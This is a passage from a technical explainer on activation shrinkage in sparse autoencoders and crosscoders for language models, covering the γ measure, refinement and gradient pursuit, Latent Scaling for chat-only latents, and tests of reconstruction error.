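The formula also holds with the centre included, because a converged autoencoder's errors average to zero. It doesn't require decoder directions at right angles or an encoder that finds the exact Lasso solution. For 25 latents whose decoder directions are at right angles, each with a true strength of 2 and an activation of 1.488, it gives 0.744, the same share as the direct calculation in the previous section.

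For any positive λ, γ must be below 1 at convergence. If it were above 1, lowering every activation would reduce both the squared error and the penalty. A value above 1 therefore suggests that training did not converge, or that the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

Gated autoencoders compute magnitudes separately from the decision about which latents are active, and apply the penalty only to that decision. Training can rescale the magnitudes without changing the penalty, so the $\lambda$ term in the argument above disappears and γ should be 1 at convergence. A measured γ of 1 confirms that the method removes the overall bias, but it is much weaker evidence that individual activations are accurate.

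### GELU-1L and Pythia-2.8B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues first measured γ on the neuron activations of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. Their Gated autoencoders had a γ close to 1 throughout. The ordinary L1 autoencoders had a γ below 1, which fell further as λ rose and L0 dropped.

They report the same pattern for Pythia-2.8B, where they trained autoencoders at five layers on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern is clearest for the attention outputs. At layer 4, raising λ from 0.00003 to 0.00008 lowered γ from 0.930 to 0.827 and L0 from 62 to 18. At layer 16, the same change lowered γ from 0.868 to 0.798. Another layer 16 autoencoder, with a λ of 0.00045, had an average of 0.3 active latents per input and a γ of 0.554.

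The pattern is weaker in the residual stream. At layer 4, all three values of γ lie between 0.966 and 0.983. At layer 12, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report γ of 0.951, 0.979 and 0.960 for λ of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00003, so the weakest penalty gave the lowest γ. But a third or more of the latents were dead in each of these layer 12 runs, so they are a poor test of how λ affects γ.

### Gemma-7B and the values above 1

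The results for Gemma-7B show both clear shrinkage and values that shrinkage can't explain. These are the L1 autoencoders for the residual stream at layer 20:

| λ | L0 | Latents alive | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00012 | 10.4 | 92.5% | 0.773 |
| 0.00010 | 13.8 | 97.5% | 0.797 |
| 0.00009 | 16.0 | 99.2% | 0.810 |
| 0.00007 | 21.3 | 99.6% | 0.824 |
| 0.00005 | 27.8 | 88.4% | 0.879 |
| 0.00004 | 46.4 | 99.9% | 0.874 |
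| 0.00003 | 25.2 | 3.1% | 0.951 |
| 0.00003 | 39.1 | 35.6% | 1.019 |
| 0.00002 | 49.4 | 8.6% | 0.983 |
| 0.000015 | 50.3 | 9.5% | 2.179 |
| 0.00001 | 124.8 | 12.3% | 0.997 |

In the six runs where most latents stayed alive, γ ranges from 0.773 to 0.879 and mostly rises as the penalty weakens. In the other five, at least 64% of the latents are dead and γ is 0.951 or more. Those five also have the weakest penalties, which would raise γ anyway.

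The attention outputs at the same layer help separate the two explanations, because at least 79% of latents stayed alive in each of the ten runs. In those runs, γ rose from 0.715 at an L0 of 10.8 to 0.895 at an L0 of 330. A weak penalty alone didn't bring γ to 1 there, so failed training probably contributed to the values near 1 in the residual stream.

A worse autoencoder can have a γ closer to 1. The run with 3.1% of its latents alive has a γ of 0.951 and recovers 90.7% of the loss. The run with a λ of 0.00007 has a γ of 0.824 but recovers 95.7% of the loss with fewer active latents.

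The value of 2.179 is even stranger. Rearranging the formula for γ gives $R = C + A(1-2/\gamma)$, so whenever γ is above 2, the squared error is larger than the squared length of the inputs. Taken at face value, this autoencoder reconstructs its inputs less accurately than an output of all zeros would, yet its loss recovered is 96%. A few reconstructions that are far too long might dominate the averages while the rest are reasonable, but this can't be confirmed from the published figures.

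Dead latents accompany many of the anomalies elsewhere in Gemma-7B. A residual-stream autoencoder at layer 6 has a γ of 1.606 with 5.1% of its latents alive, and one at layer 27 has a γ of 1.564 with 2.0% alive. But an autoencoder at layer 13 with 8.6% alive has an unremarkable γ of 0.903, and a Gated autoencoder at layer 6 has a γ of 2.56 with 84.7% alive. Two autoencoders for the MLP outputs at layer 6 have the same λ but different learning rates. One has a γ of 0.794 with 82% of its latents alive, and the other has a γ of 1.189 with 70% alive.

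Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute irregularities in their reconstruction-quality curves to training difficulties. They found few patterns in which of their runs ended with many dead latents, and reported that resetting dead latents during training raised L0 and made settings harder to compare. A γ near or above 1 in an L1 autoencoder is therefore a reason to check its dead latents and reconstruction error before concluding that it has no shrinkage.

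Even healthy runs on the same model with about the same L0 can have different values of γ. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, with an L0 of about 16, γ is 0.852 for MLP outputs, 0.810 for the residual stream and 0.755 for attention outputs.

### What a single number hides

Strong latents dominate γ because it depends on squared lengths. In the earlier table, latents with true strengths of 5 and 1 lose 10% and 51% of their activation, respectively. If two such latents are at right angles and active together, γ is 0.889, close to the value for the strong latent alone. An analysis that relies on weak activations could therefore be badly distorted even when γ is fairly high.

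Errors can also cancel in γ when some activations are too low and others are too high. For example, if two latents at right angles both have a true strength of 2, and their activations are 1.4 and 2.36, γ is 1.00. Overlapping decoder directions can produce this mix of errors.

The learned centre can also hide shrinkage, because γ uses the whole reconstruction and the L1 penalty doesn't apply to the centre. Suppose the centre has length 10 and a latent at right angles to it has a true strength of 5 but an activation of 4. Then γ is $116/120 = 0.967$ with the centre included, compared with 0.8 when measured from the centre. A very strong latent can have a similar effect, because subtracting a constant changes its activation by only a small fraction. Either effect could help explain why γ stays so close to 1 in the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B. Subtracting the centre from both vectors before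 computing γ would test the first possibility.

γ also gives more weight to long inputs. For example, an autoencoder might reconstruct 99 inputs of length 10 in the right direction but at only 75% of their length, and one input of length 300 perfectly. The L2 ratio is then 0.75, because it averages over inputs equally, while γ is 0.98. Here the L2 ratio, though cruder, better describes a typical input. Computing γ separately for short and long inputs would reveal the difference.

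Finally, γ can't detect underestimates that already minimise the squared error. In the earlier example of regression dilution, noise halves a rare concept's activations, yet γ is exactly 1 because any common rescaling would increase the error. The refinement test, which re-optimises each input's active latents separately, stops errors in different latents from cancelling out, but it also relies on squared error instead of known true strengths.

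## Testing for shrinkage by re-optimising the active latents

The refinement test keeps the latents the encoder activates for each input and finds the activation values that best reconstruct the input using only those latents. If these values are consistently higher than the encoder's, the encoder's activations are too low. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test as a measure of shrinkage in autoencoders for language models. The test adapts older methods from sparse coding and regression, such as the relaxed Lasso.

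### The procedure

1. Run the encoder on a batch of inputs held out from training and save the activations.
2. For each input, record the active set $S$, the latents whose activations are above zero.
3. Fix the decoder directions and the centre. Starting from the saved activations, minimise the squared error over the latents in $S$, with no penalty and no activation below zero. All other latents stay off.
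4. Compare the new activations with the saved ones.

Step 3 solves a separate small problem for each input. With the active decoder directions as the columns of $D$ and $\mathbf{x}$ measured from the centre, the problem is

$$\min_{\mathbf{a}\,\ge\,0}\ \|\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{a}\|_2^2 .$$

Gao and colleagues solve it by projected gradient descent, which repeats the update

$$\mathbf{a} \leftarrow \max\big(\mathbf{a} + \eta\, D^\top(\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{a}),\ 0\big).$$

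The vector $\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{a}$ is the part of the input not yet reconstructed. Its inner product with a latent's decoder direction is positive if that latent's activation should increase and negative if it should decrease. The maximum then resets any negative activation to zero. If there are $k$ active latents and their decoder directions have unit length, a step size of $\eta = 1/k$ is always small enough for the error to fall steadily.

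### A two-latent example

Take the earlier pair of latents with a cosine of 0.5, true strengths of 2 and 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The penalty lowers their activations to 1.67 and 0.67. With $\eta = 0.5$, refinement proceeds as follows:

| Step | First latent | Second latent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 1.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 1.917 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 1.979 | 0.979 | 0.001 |
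| Limit | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Refinement recovers the true strengths exactly because the input contains nothing except these two directions and both latents are active.

The non-negativity constraint matters when the encoder has activated a latent by mistake. Suppose the same two latents have activations of 1.5 and 0.1, and the input's inner products with their directions are 2 and 0.6. Ordinary least squares would give 2.27 and −0.53, but the autoencoder cannot produce negative activations. With the constraint, the first activation rises to 2 and the second falls to 0.

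### Reading the result

The evidence for shrinkage is a consistent increase in the activations after refinement. A lower squared error is not enough, because refinement also lowers the error of any encoder that gets some activations too high and others too low. Refinement can't increase the error, since the encoder's own activations are among the candidates.

Training with an L1 penalty should produce such a move even if the encoder is a poor approximation to the Lasso. Raising a latent's encoder bias slightly raises its activation by the same amount on every input where it is active. At convergence this change can't lower the average loss, so if $\mathbf{r}$ is the reconstruction error vector,

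$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}\ \big|\ f_i>0\big] = \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

The left side is the average update to latent $i$ in the first refinement step, before multiplying by $\eta$. It is positive for every live latent in an L1 autoencoder, and zero if the loss has no penalty. (Gao and colleagues' TopK encoder has no per-latent bias, so in their case the activation-weighted average is zero.) When decoder directions are orthogonal, this update equals the full change from refinement, and activations rise by $\lambda/2$ on average. When directions overlap, some activations can rise by more and others can fall.

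The result also depends on the averaging method. In the first example, the two activations rise by 20% and 50%, which averages to 35%, but their sum rises by only 29%. The average must also include latents that refinement switches off. In the second example, the mean change is +0.2 across both latents, but +0.5 without the one that fell to zero. Plotting the change against the original activation is more informative than any single average, because the rise should be roughly constant if soft thresholding caused the shrinkage and proportional to the activation if a simple scaling error did.

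Refined activations can differ from the true strengths. If a concept is present but its latent is off, refinement assigns part of that concept to any active latents that overlap with it. Suppose one latent has a true strength of 2, and an inactive latent with a cosine of 0.5 to it should have had an activation of 0.4. Refinement then raises the first latent to 2.2. If the cosine were −0.5, refinement would give 1.8. Running the same test on an autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty, at a similar L0, helps show how much of the increase comes from this effect.

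### ReLU and TopK autoencoders on language models

Gao and colleagues ran this test on ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty and on TopK autoencoders trained without one. Their study covers the residual streams of GPT-2 small and of models in the GPT-4 family. Refinement tended to raise activations in the ReLU autoencoders. In the TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller and showed no upward or downward bias. They published the distribution of changes without an average percentage, so the result shows the direction of the error but not its typical size.

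Reconstruction error fell noticeably in both types of autoencoder. Substituting the refined reconstructions into the language model also improved its next-token predictions in both cases. The TopK result confirms that a drop in error doesn't imply shrinkage.

A likely reason for the TopK improvement is that a single matrix followed by a simple nonlinearity can't compute the best activations for every input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a version of this for inputs built from more concepts than they have coordinates, with two or more concepts present at once, and calls the shortfall an amortisation gap. For a latent to ignore another concept, its encoder row must be at right angles to that concept's direction. In two dimensions, a row can be at right angles to only one other direction, so some interference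 remains and can make an activation too high or too low. Refinement removes part of this error by taking account of which latents are active together.

Refinement closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the ReLU and TopK autoencoders. No correction of magnitudes can do better, because refinement already finds the lowest squared error possible with a given decoder and active set. A gain for each latent, for instance, can match that error only if it gives the best activations on every input. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of active latents or from the decoder directions, which rescaling activations doesn't change.

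### A reproduction where the concepts are known

In July 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* repeated the test on a synthetic model that compresses 32 concepts into 8 dimensions. Each concept is absent with a probability of 95% and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The training loss gave some concepts more weight than others, and the model dropped the 10 least important and represented the other 22 well. The study then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the model's 8-dimensional vectors and refined the activations for 5,000 held-out vectors:

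| Autoencoder | L0 | Change in mean activation | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The two methods differ clearly in how much the activations change, but the error falls by a large amount for both. The study gives only one figure per method in this test, with no spread across training runs, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the contrast between the methods.

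The L1 autoencoder also had faults that refinement couldn't repair. On average across three training runs, 77% of the 22 represented concepts had a closely matching decoder direction in the L1 autoencoder, compared with 100% for TopK. Some of the activations that rose may therefore belong to latents that don't correspond to any one concept.

### Why 91% does not carry over to language models

The synthetic vectors have only 8 dimensions, so refining four active latents can remove much of even a random error. If an error vector points in a random direction in $n$ dimensions, adjusting $k$ activations without the non-negativity constraint removes $k/n$ of its squared length on average. This is 50% for four latents in 8 dimensions, but only about 4% for 22 latents in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M. This effect could account for a large part of the improvement in the synthetic test, including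 the 64.8% improvement for TopK.

The synthetic vectors also contain almost nothing beyond the 22 represented concepts. On average, only about one concept is present at a time, fewer than the number of active latents. An autoencoder that has learned the right directions can therefore bring the error close to zero by correcting the latents' magnitudes. A language model's vectors contain concepts that have no latent or whose latents are off, and refinement can recover these only where they overlap with active latents.

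The synthetic and language-model results also seem to differ in which autoencoder has the lower error after refinement. In the synthetic model, the average squared error before refinement was 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK at these settings. If the refined autoencoders started near those averages, they finished at about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK, which would give L1 the lower error. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, the refined ReLU autoencoders remained behind TopK. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* presents its absolute numbers as calibration for an easy case and warns against reading them as benchmarks for production models.

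### Inference-time optimisation also chooses new latents

Inference-time optimisation also keeps the decoder fixed and computes activations separately for each input, but it selects the active latents itself instead of using the encoder's active set. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described a version in April 2024 that uses an algorithm called gradient pursuit. The algorithm starts with every latent at zero. At each step, it adds the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the remaining error, adjusts the activations of all the latents selected so far, and sets any negative activations to zero. It stops after a preset number of steps.

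Gradient pursuit can select different latents from those the encoder would choose. In the earlier example, latents B and C are at right angles and both have a true strength of 2. Latent A has a cosine of 0.6 with each of them. The input's inner product is 2.4 with A and 2 with B or C, so gradient pursuit chooses A first, even though A's true strength is zero. If the encoder had activated all three latents, refinement would instead lower A to zero and set B and C to 2.

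A higher average activation after inference-time optimisation is weak evidence of shrinkage. The GDM Mech Interp Team note that gradient pursuit's smallest non-zero activation is often far larger than the encoder's, because autoencoders leave many latents weakly active. Replacing many weak latents with a few strong ones would raise the average even if the encoder had estimated every activation correctly.

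In the discussion below the post, a member of the team reported comparing gradient pursuit with two more limited corrections. One chose latents with the encoder and then optimised their activations, much like refinement. The other learned a scale after training to counter shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently outperformed both, which suggests that the encoder's choice of latents was also reducing accuracy. For reconstructions with 20 active latents, the team also got better results from a decoder trained with about 100 active latents than from an autoencoder trained to use 20. Both findings are consistent with the gap that remained after refinement in Gao and colleagues' results.

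Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the chosen latents match real concepts. Gradient pursuit is closely related to matching pursuit, and *SynthSAEBench*, which tests autoencoders on synthetic data with known concepts, finds that those based on matching pursuit can exploit noise from superposition to improve reconstruction. Refinement is less prone to this because it can't activate new latents, but it can still fit noise by adjusting the active ones.

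### Refinement as a permanent repair

Someone could replace the encoder's activations with refined ones every time they use the autoencoder. This would need no further training, but they would have to solve an optimisation problem for every token rather than just run the encoder once.

Re-optimising the active latents can take little arithmetic. An autoencoder with 512 inputs and 2,048 latents needs about a million multiplications to encode one vector. If 22 latents are active, computing the inner products among their directions takes about 250,000 multiplications, and each refinement step takes about 500 more. A hundred steps, including the inner products, would take less than a third as many multiplications as the encoder.

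Each input has a different active set, and graphics processors handle such irregular calculations poorly. The GDM Mech Interp Team's code for gradient pursuit therefore multiplies by the full decoder matrix three times per step. Each multiplication takes about as much arithmetic as the encoder, so 22 steps would take about 66 times as much as encoding the input once. O'Neill and colleagues used 100 optimisation steps per batch when they trained a sparse-coding alternative on GPT-2 small.

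In an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, a latent's activation depends only on its own encoder score, but after refinement it also depends on which other latents are active. Two inputs with the same score can therefore receive different activations. The effect is greatest when active directions nearly coincide. If two latents have a cosine of 0.95, adding 0.1 to the input's inner product with the first direction, while leaving its inner product with the second unchanged, raises the first activation by 1.03 and lowers the second by 0.97, provided neither reaches zero. Their sum changes by only 0.05. Refined values can therefore give a reliable estimate of average shrinkage even when individual activations are too unstable to compare between inputs.

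## Judging whether shrinkage distorts a given analysis

Many analyses still give correct results when all of an autoencoder's activations are 20% too low. Guessing a latent's meaning from its strongest examples depends only on the order of its activations, but feeding reconstructions back into the language model also depends on how large the activations are. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* lists ranking latents by magnitude, thresholding anomaly signals, and comparing strength across inputs as uses that the bias affects. The third is too broad, because some comparisons across inputs remain correct despite the bias.

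### What survives when a latent is off by a constant factor

Suppose a latent outputs $f = mg$, where $g$ is the correct activation and $m$ is a positive constant such as 0.8. Then $f$ is above zero on the same inputs as $g$ and ranks all inputs in the same order, so the latent's top examples are also the same. A classifier that flags inputs where $g$ exceeds $t$ will flag the same inputs using $f$ if its threshold is changed to $mt$.

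Shrinkage also does not distort the predictions of a linear classifier that combines many latents, provided the classifier is refit without regularisation, because dividing a latent's weight by $m$ cancels the error. A penalty on the weights makes the cancellation incomplete, because a shrunken latent needs a larger weight to have the same effect and the penalty keeps that weight too small.

L1 shrinkage is closer to a constant subtraction than to a constant factor, and subtraction preserves less:

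| Quantity | One latent multiplied by a constant | The same constant subtracted from every latent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which a latent fires | Same | Weakest ones lost |
| Top examples and order of activations | Same | Same where the latent still fires |
| Single-latent classifier, threshold refitted | Same | Same, unless the best threshold is below the amount subtracted |
| Ratio of a latent's activations on two inputs | Same | Changes |
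| Order of different latents on one input | Can change | Same among those still active |
| Attribution scores and fixed thresholds | Change | Change |
| Residual and reconstruction | Change | Change |

When decoder directions overlap, shrinkage can change the order of a single latent's activations, because the amount subtracted depends on which other latents are active. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent with a true strength of 2 drops to 1.5 when the only other active latent has an orthogonal decoder direction. On another input, where its true strength is 1.9 and the two directions have a cosine of 0.5, it drops only to 1.57, so the weaker example ranks higher. This matters little when reading a latent's top 20 examples, since the examples that swap places had similar strengths.

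### What depends on the size of an activation

A common attribution score multiplies a latent's activation by the slope of some output along its decoder direction. Suppose latent A has a true strength of 3 and a slope of 1, while latent B has a true strength of 1 and a slope of 3.5. Their correct scores are 3 and 3.5, so B matters more. If shrinkage subtracts 0.5 from each activation, the scores become 2.5 and 1.75, and A ranks first. The total also falls from 6.5 to 4.25, and the missing 2.25 is attributed to the residual, the part of the input that the autoencoder leaves unexplained. An analyst would wrongly conclude that about a third of the effect comes from something that no latent represents.

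The same error affects interventions and alarms that rely on activations. Removing a concept by subtracting $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from the language model's vector leaves 0.5 of latent A's concept behind. Steering, which adds a latent's direction to push the model towards a concept, is too weak if its strength is a multiple of the latent's largest recorded activation. An alarm that goes off at an activation of 2 misses every input with a true strength between 2 and 2.5.

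Shrinkage also complicates any study of the reconstruction error, because the error then includes part of the concepts that the autoencoder has already found. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the input can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Shrinkage could make the error predictable, but so could a concept that has a direction but no latent. Predictability alone therefore doesn't identify the cause. Refitting the activations before studying the error would remove the part due to shrinkage.

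Comparisons between latents across inputs can go wrong even when every single-input ranking is right. Take two latents at right angles that each lose 0.5:

| | A, true | B, true | A's true share | A, shrunk | B, shrunk | A's shrunk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 5.5 | 1.5 | 79% |
| Input 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 70% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

A's true share is larger in input 1 than in input 2, but the shrunken activations make it look larger in input 2. The table's columns show a second reversal. From input 2 to input 1, A's true strength grows more than B's (4.3-fold versus 3.3-fold), but its activation grows less (6.1-fold versus 15-fold).

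Giving each latent its own gain can't undo this reversal. The gains multiply the ratio of A to B by the same number on both inputs, so the input with the higher ratio still has the higher ratio afterward. Adding 0.5 back to each active latent would undo the reversal.

### Latents that looked unique to a chat model

In one case, an L1 penalty led researchers to a false conclusion about what fine-tuning adds to a language model. They were using crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of latents for two models, typically a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model were also present in the base model.

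A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one activation $f_j$ per latent. Each latent has two decoder vectors, which write to the two reconstructions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}.$$

These decoder vectors don't have unit length. The penalty closes the usual scaling loophole by including their norms:

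$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right).$$

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base decoder vector has nothing to reconstruct and its norm should go to zero. Earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, therefore classified latents by their relative norm difference. If $p$ and $q$ are the norms of a latent's chat and base decoder vectors, this is

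$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{p-q}{\max(p,\,q)}\right).$$

A value of 1 means the base norm is zero, and 0.5 means the two norms are equal. Minder and colleagues call latents above 0.9 "chat-only" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared". They object that a zero norm doesn't imply that the concept is missing from the base model, and they identify two ways the penalty can produce a zero norm.

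The first is complete shrinkage, where the penalty pushes the base decoder to zero although the latent could help reconstruct the base model. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. Write $a$ and $b$ for the latent's contributions to the two reconstructions, each an activation times a decoder norm. With a squared-error loss, the crosscoder minimises

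$$(a-1)^2 + (b-0.5)^2 + \lambda(a+b).$$

This applies soft thresholding to each model separately. At $\lambda=1$, it gives $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, which raises $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ from its correct value of 0.75 to 1 and makes a concept that is half as strong in the base model look absent from it.

Adding the two norms separately makes this outcome more likely. Minder and colleagues compare the crosscoder with an ordinary autoencoder trained on the two models' vectors joined end to end, whose penalty uses $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. The slope of that penalty with respect to the base norm approaches zero as the norm does. The crosscoder's penalty has a constant slope, which pushes small norms to zero.

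The second is latent decoupling, where two latents split the work of one. Instead of a shared latent with activation $\alpha$, the crosscoder can learn one latent that writes only to the base model and another that writes only to the chat model, both with activation $\alpha$. The reconstructions are identical, and so is the penalty, because

$$\alpha\left(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|\right) = \alpha\left(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|+0\right) + \alpha\left(0+\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

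Decoupling can occur even when every magnitude is correct, so it is distinct from shrinkage. It happens because an L1 penalty depends on total magnitude, regardless of how many latents supply it. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations across a batch of inputs. Decoupling uses two of these activations where the shared solution uses one, so BatchTopK favours the shared solution.

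### Latent Scaling

To find out whether a chat-only latent is present in the base model, Minder and colleagues ignore its base decoder and ask how well its chat decoder explains the base model's activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, adapts Wright and Sharkey's idea of rescaling latents after training. It fits one number per latent by least squares over many inputs. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the base model's vector on input $i$, $s_i$ is the latent's activation there, and $\mathbf{u}$ is its chat decoder vector, then

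$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\mathbf{v}_i - \beta s_i \mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2 = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)}{\|\mathbf{u}\|_2^2\,\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

If the latent has a unit decoder and is either on or off, and the concept has strength $\alpha$ whenever it is present, then $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires.

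Overlap with other concepts can make $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ positive even for a concept the base model lacks. Minder and colleagues therefore divide it by $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, the coefficient from the same regression on the chat model's activations. The ratio $\nu_j$ is near 0 for a chat-specific latent and near 1 for one that is equally present in both models. A per-latent gain does not change the ratio, because multiplying the latent's activations by a constant divides both coefficients by that constant.

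Two further ratios separate the causes. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ replaces each model's activations with what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. If the penalty zeroed the base decoder, the concept will still be in the base model's remainder. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses each model's reconstruction instead, and is high if other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5.

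For single concepts with $\lambda = 1$ and the same direction in both models, the ratios are:

| Case | Chat strength | Base strength | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ | $\nu$ | $\nu^\varepsilon$ | $\nu^r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete shrinkage | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Chat-specific | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

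The norm difference is 1 in the last three rows, but the ratios differ. Complete shrinkage gives $\nu = 0.5$, the correct ratio of base to chat strength. The 0.25 in the decoupling row comes from ordinary shrinkage of the base-only latent, which reconstructs only 1.5 of the concept's strength of 2.

### How many chat-only latents were false

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per input. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder only 134. They then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, counting a latent as falsely attributed if its ratio exceeded 0.6:

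| Models compared | L1: chat-only by norm | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only by norm | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and a further RL fine-tune | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

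In the last two rows, "chat-only" means unique to the more heavily fine-tuned model. BatchTopK has no false chat-only latents in those rows, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because none of its latents qualified as unique based on their norms.

These counts combine both failures. Complete shrinkage alone gives a $\nu$ no higher than the error ratio, which reached only about 0.5 for chat-only latents on Gemma 2 2B. Latent decoupling therefore probably contributed to most of the 2,132 latents above 0.6. Complete shrinkage can still make a latent fail the stricter test, which requires an error ratio below 0.2.

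Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs produced by decoupling, in which a chat-only latent's decoder had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a base-only latent's decoder. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so some of them may reflect a real difference in when the two models use the same concept. The "false" label best fits pairs whose latents fire together.

The two crosscoders captured the difference between the models about equally well. On 512 chat interactions, Minder and colleagues added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities match and grows as they differ. Adding all latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses for both crosscoders, and by 78% over the first nine tokens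 they scored.

The difference appeared when they tried to pick out the latents responsible. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest norm differences from each crosscoder and split them into a higher and a lower half by norm difference. For BatchTopK, the higher half reduced the early-token divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the lower half. For L1, the higher half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead identified a half that did nearly as well as BatchTopK's higher half. The L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but its decoder norms didn't reliably identify them.

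Applying a gain to each latent wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because the gain multiplies both decoder vectors and leaves a zero vector at zero. Correcting it requires using the base model's activations, as Latent Scaling does. Even then, Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that now appears in different contexts.

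### Whether short reconstructions explain the damage to predictions

Replacing a model's activation with a reconstruction exposes the language model to every error in the autoencoder at once. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested how much of the resulting damage comes from reconstructions being too short. He used Joseph Bloom's residual-stream autoencoders for GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens and compared several replacements:

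- the reconstruction itself;
- the reconstruction, stretched to the length of the original vector;
- the original vector, shortened to the length of the reconstruction;
- a random vector at the same distance from the original as the reconstruction.

Shortening the original vector produced almost no KL divergence. The reconstruction's divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random vector, depending on the layer, and correcting the reconstruction's length raised it slightly. The excess divergence therefore came from the direction of the error.

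Gurnee briefly explains the slight increase geometrically, noting that the stretched reconstruction is further from the original. In the earlier example, where the input (4, 3) is reconstructed as (4, 0), the squared error is 9. Stretching the output to the original length gives (5, 0) and raises the squared error to 10, because matching the norm overcorrects whenever part of the input is missing from the reconstruction.

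The test doesn't fully support Gurnee's conclusion that shrinkage doesn't cause the excess, because stretching a whole vector corrects only shrinkage that is proportional across latents. If two latents at right angles have true strengths of 5 and 1 and each loses 0.512, restoring the total length brings them to 5.07 and 0.55. The weaker one is still 45% too low, and the vector still points in the wrong direction. Refinement, which corrects each latent separately, improved predictions in Gao and colleagues' tests, but it did so for TopK autoencoders too.

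For attention outputs, the reconstruction's divergence was 0.9 to 1.7 times that of the random vector, depending on the layer, and the change in norm accounted for more of the difference. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap because replacing one layer's output changes far less than replacing the whole residual stream.

Much of the excess may come from the choice of comparison. Gurnee's random vectors point in all directions equally, but a language model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Gurnee noted that if a model ignores half of its dimensions, much of the random noise lies in those dimensions and has no effect. A commenter on the post suggested a related explanation, that errors along directions the model uses should do more damage than random noise of the same length. Wrong magnitudes on correct decoder directions would produce such errors. But if this were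 the explanation, nearly every reconstruction should do more damage than random vectors, and Gurnee found many that did about the same amount.

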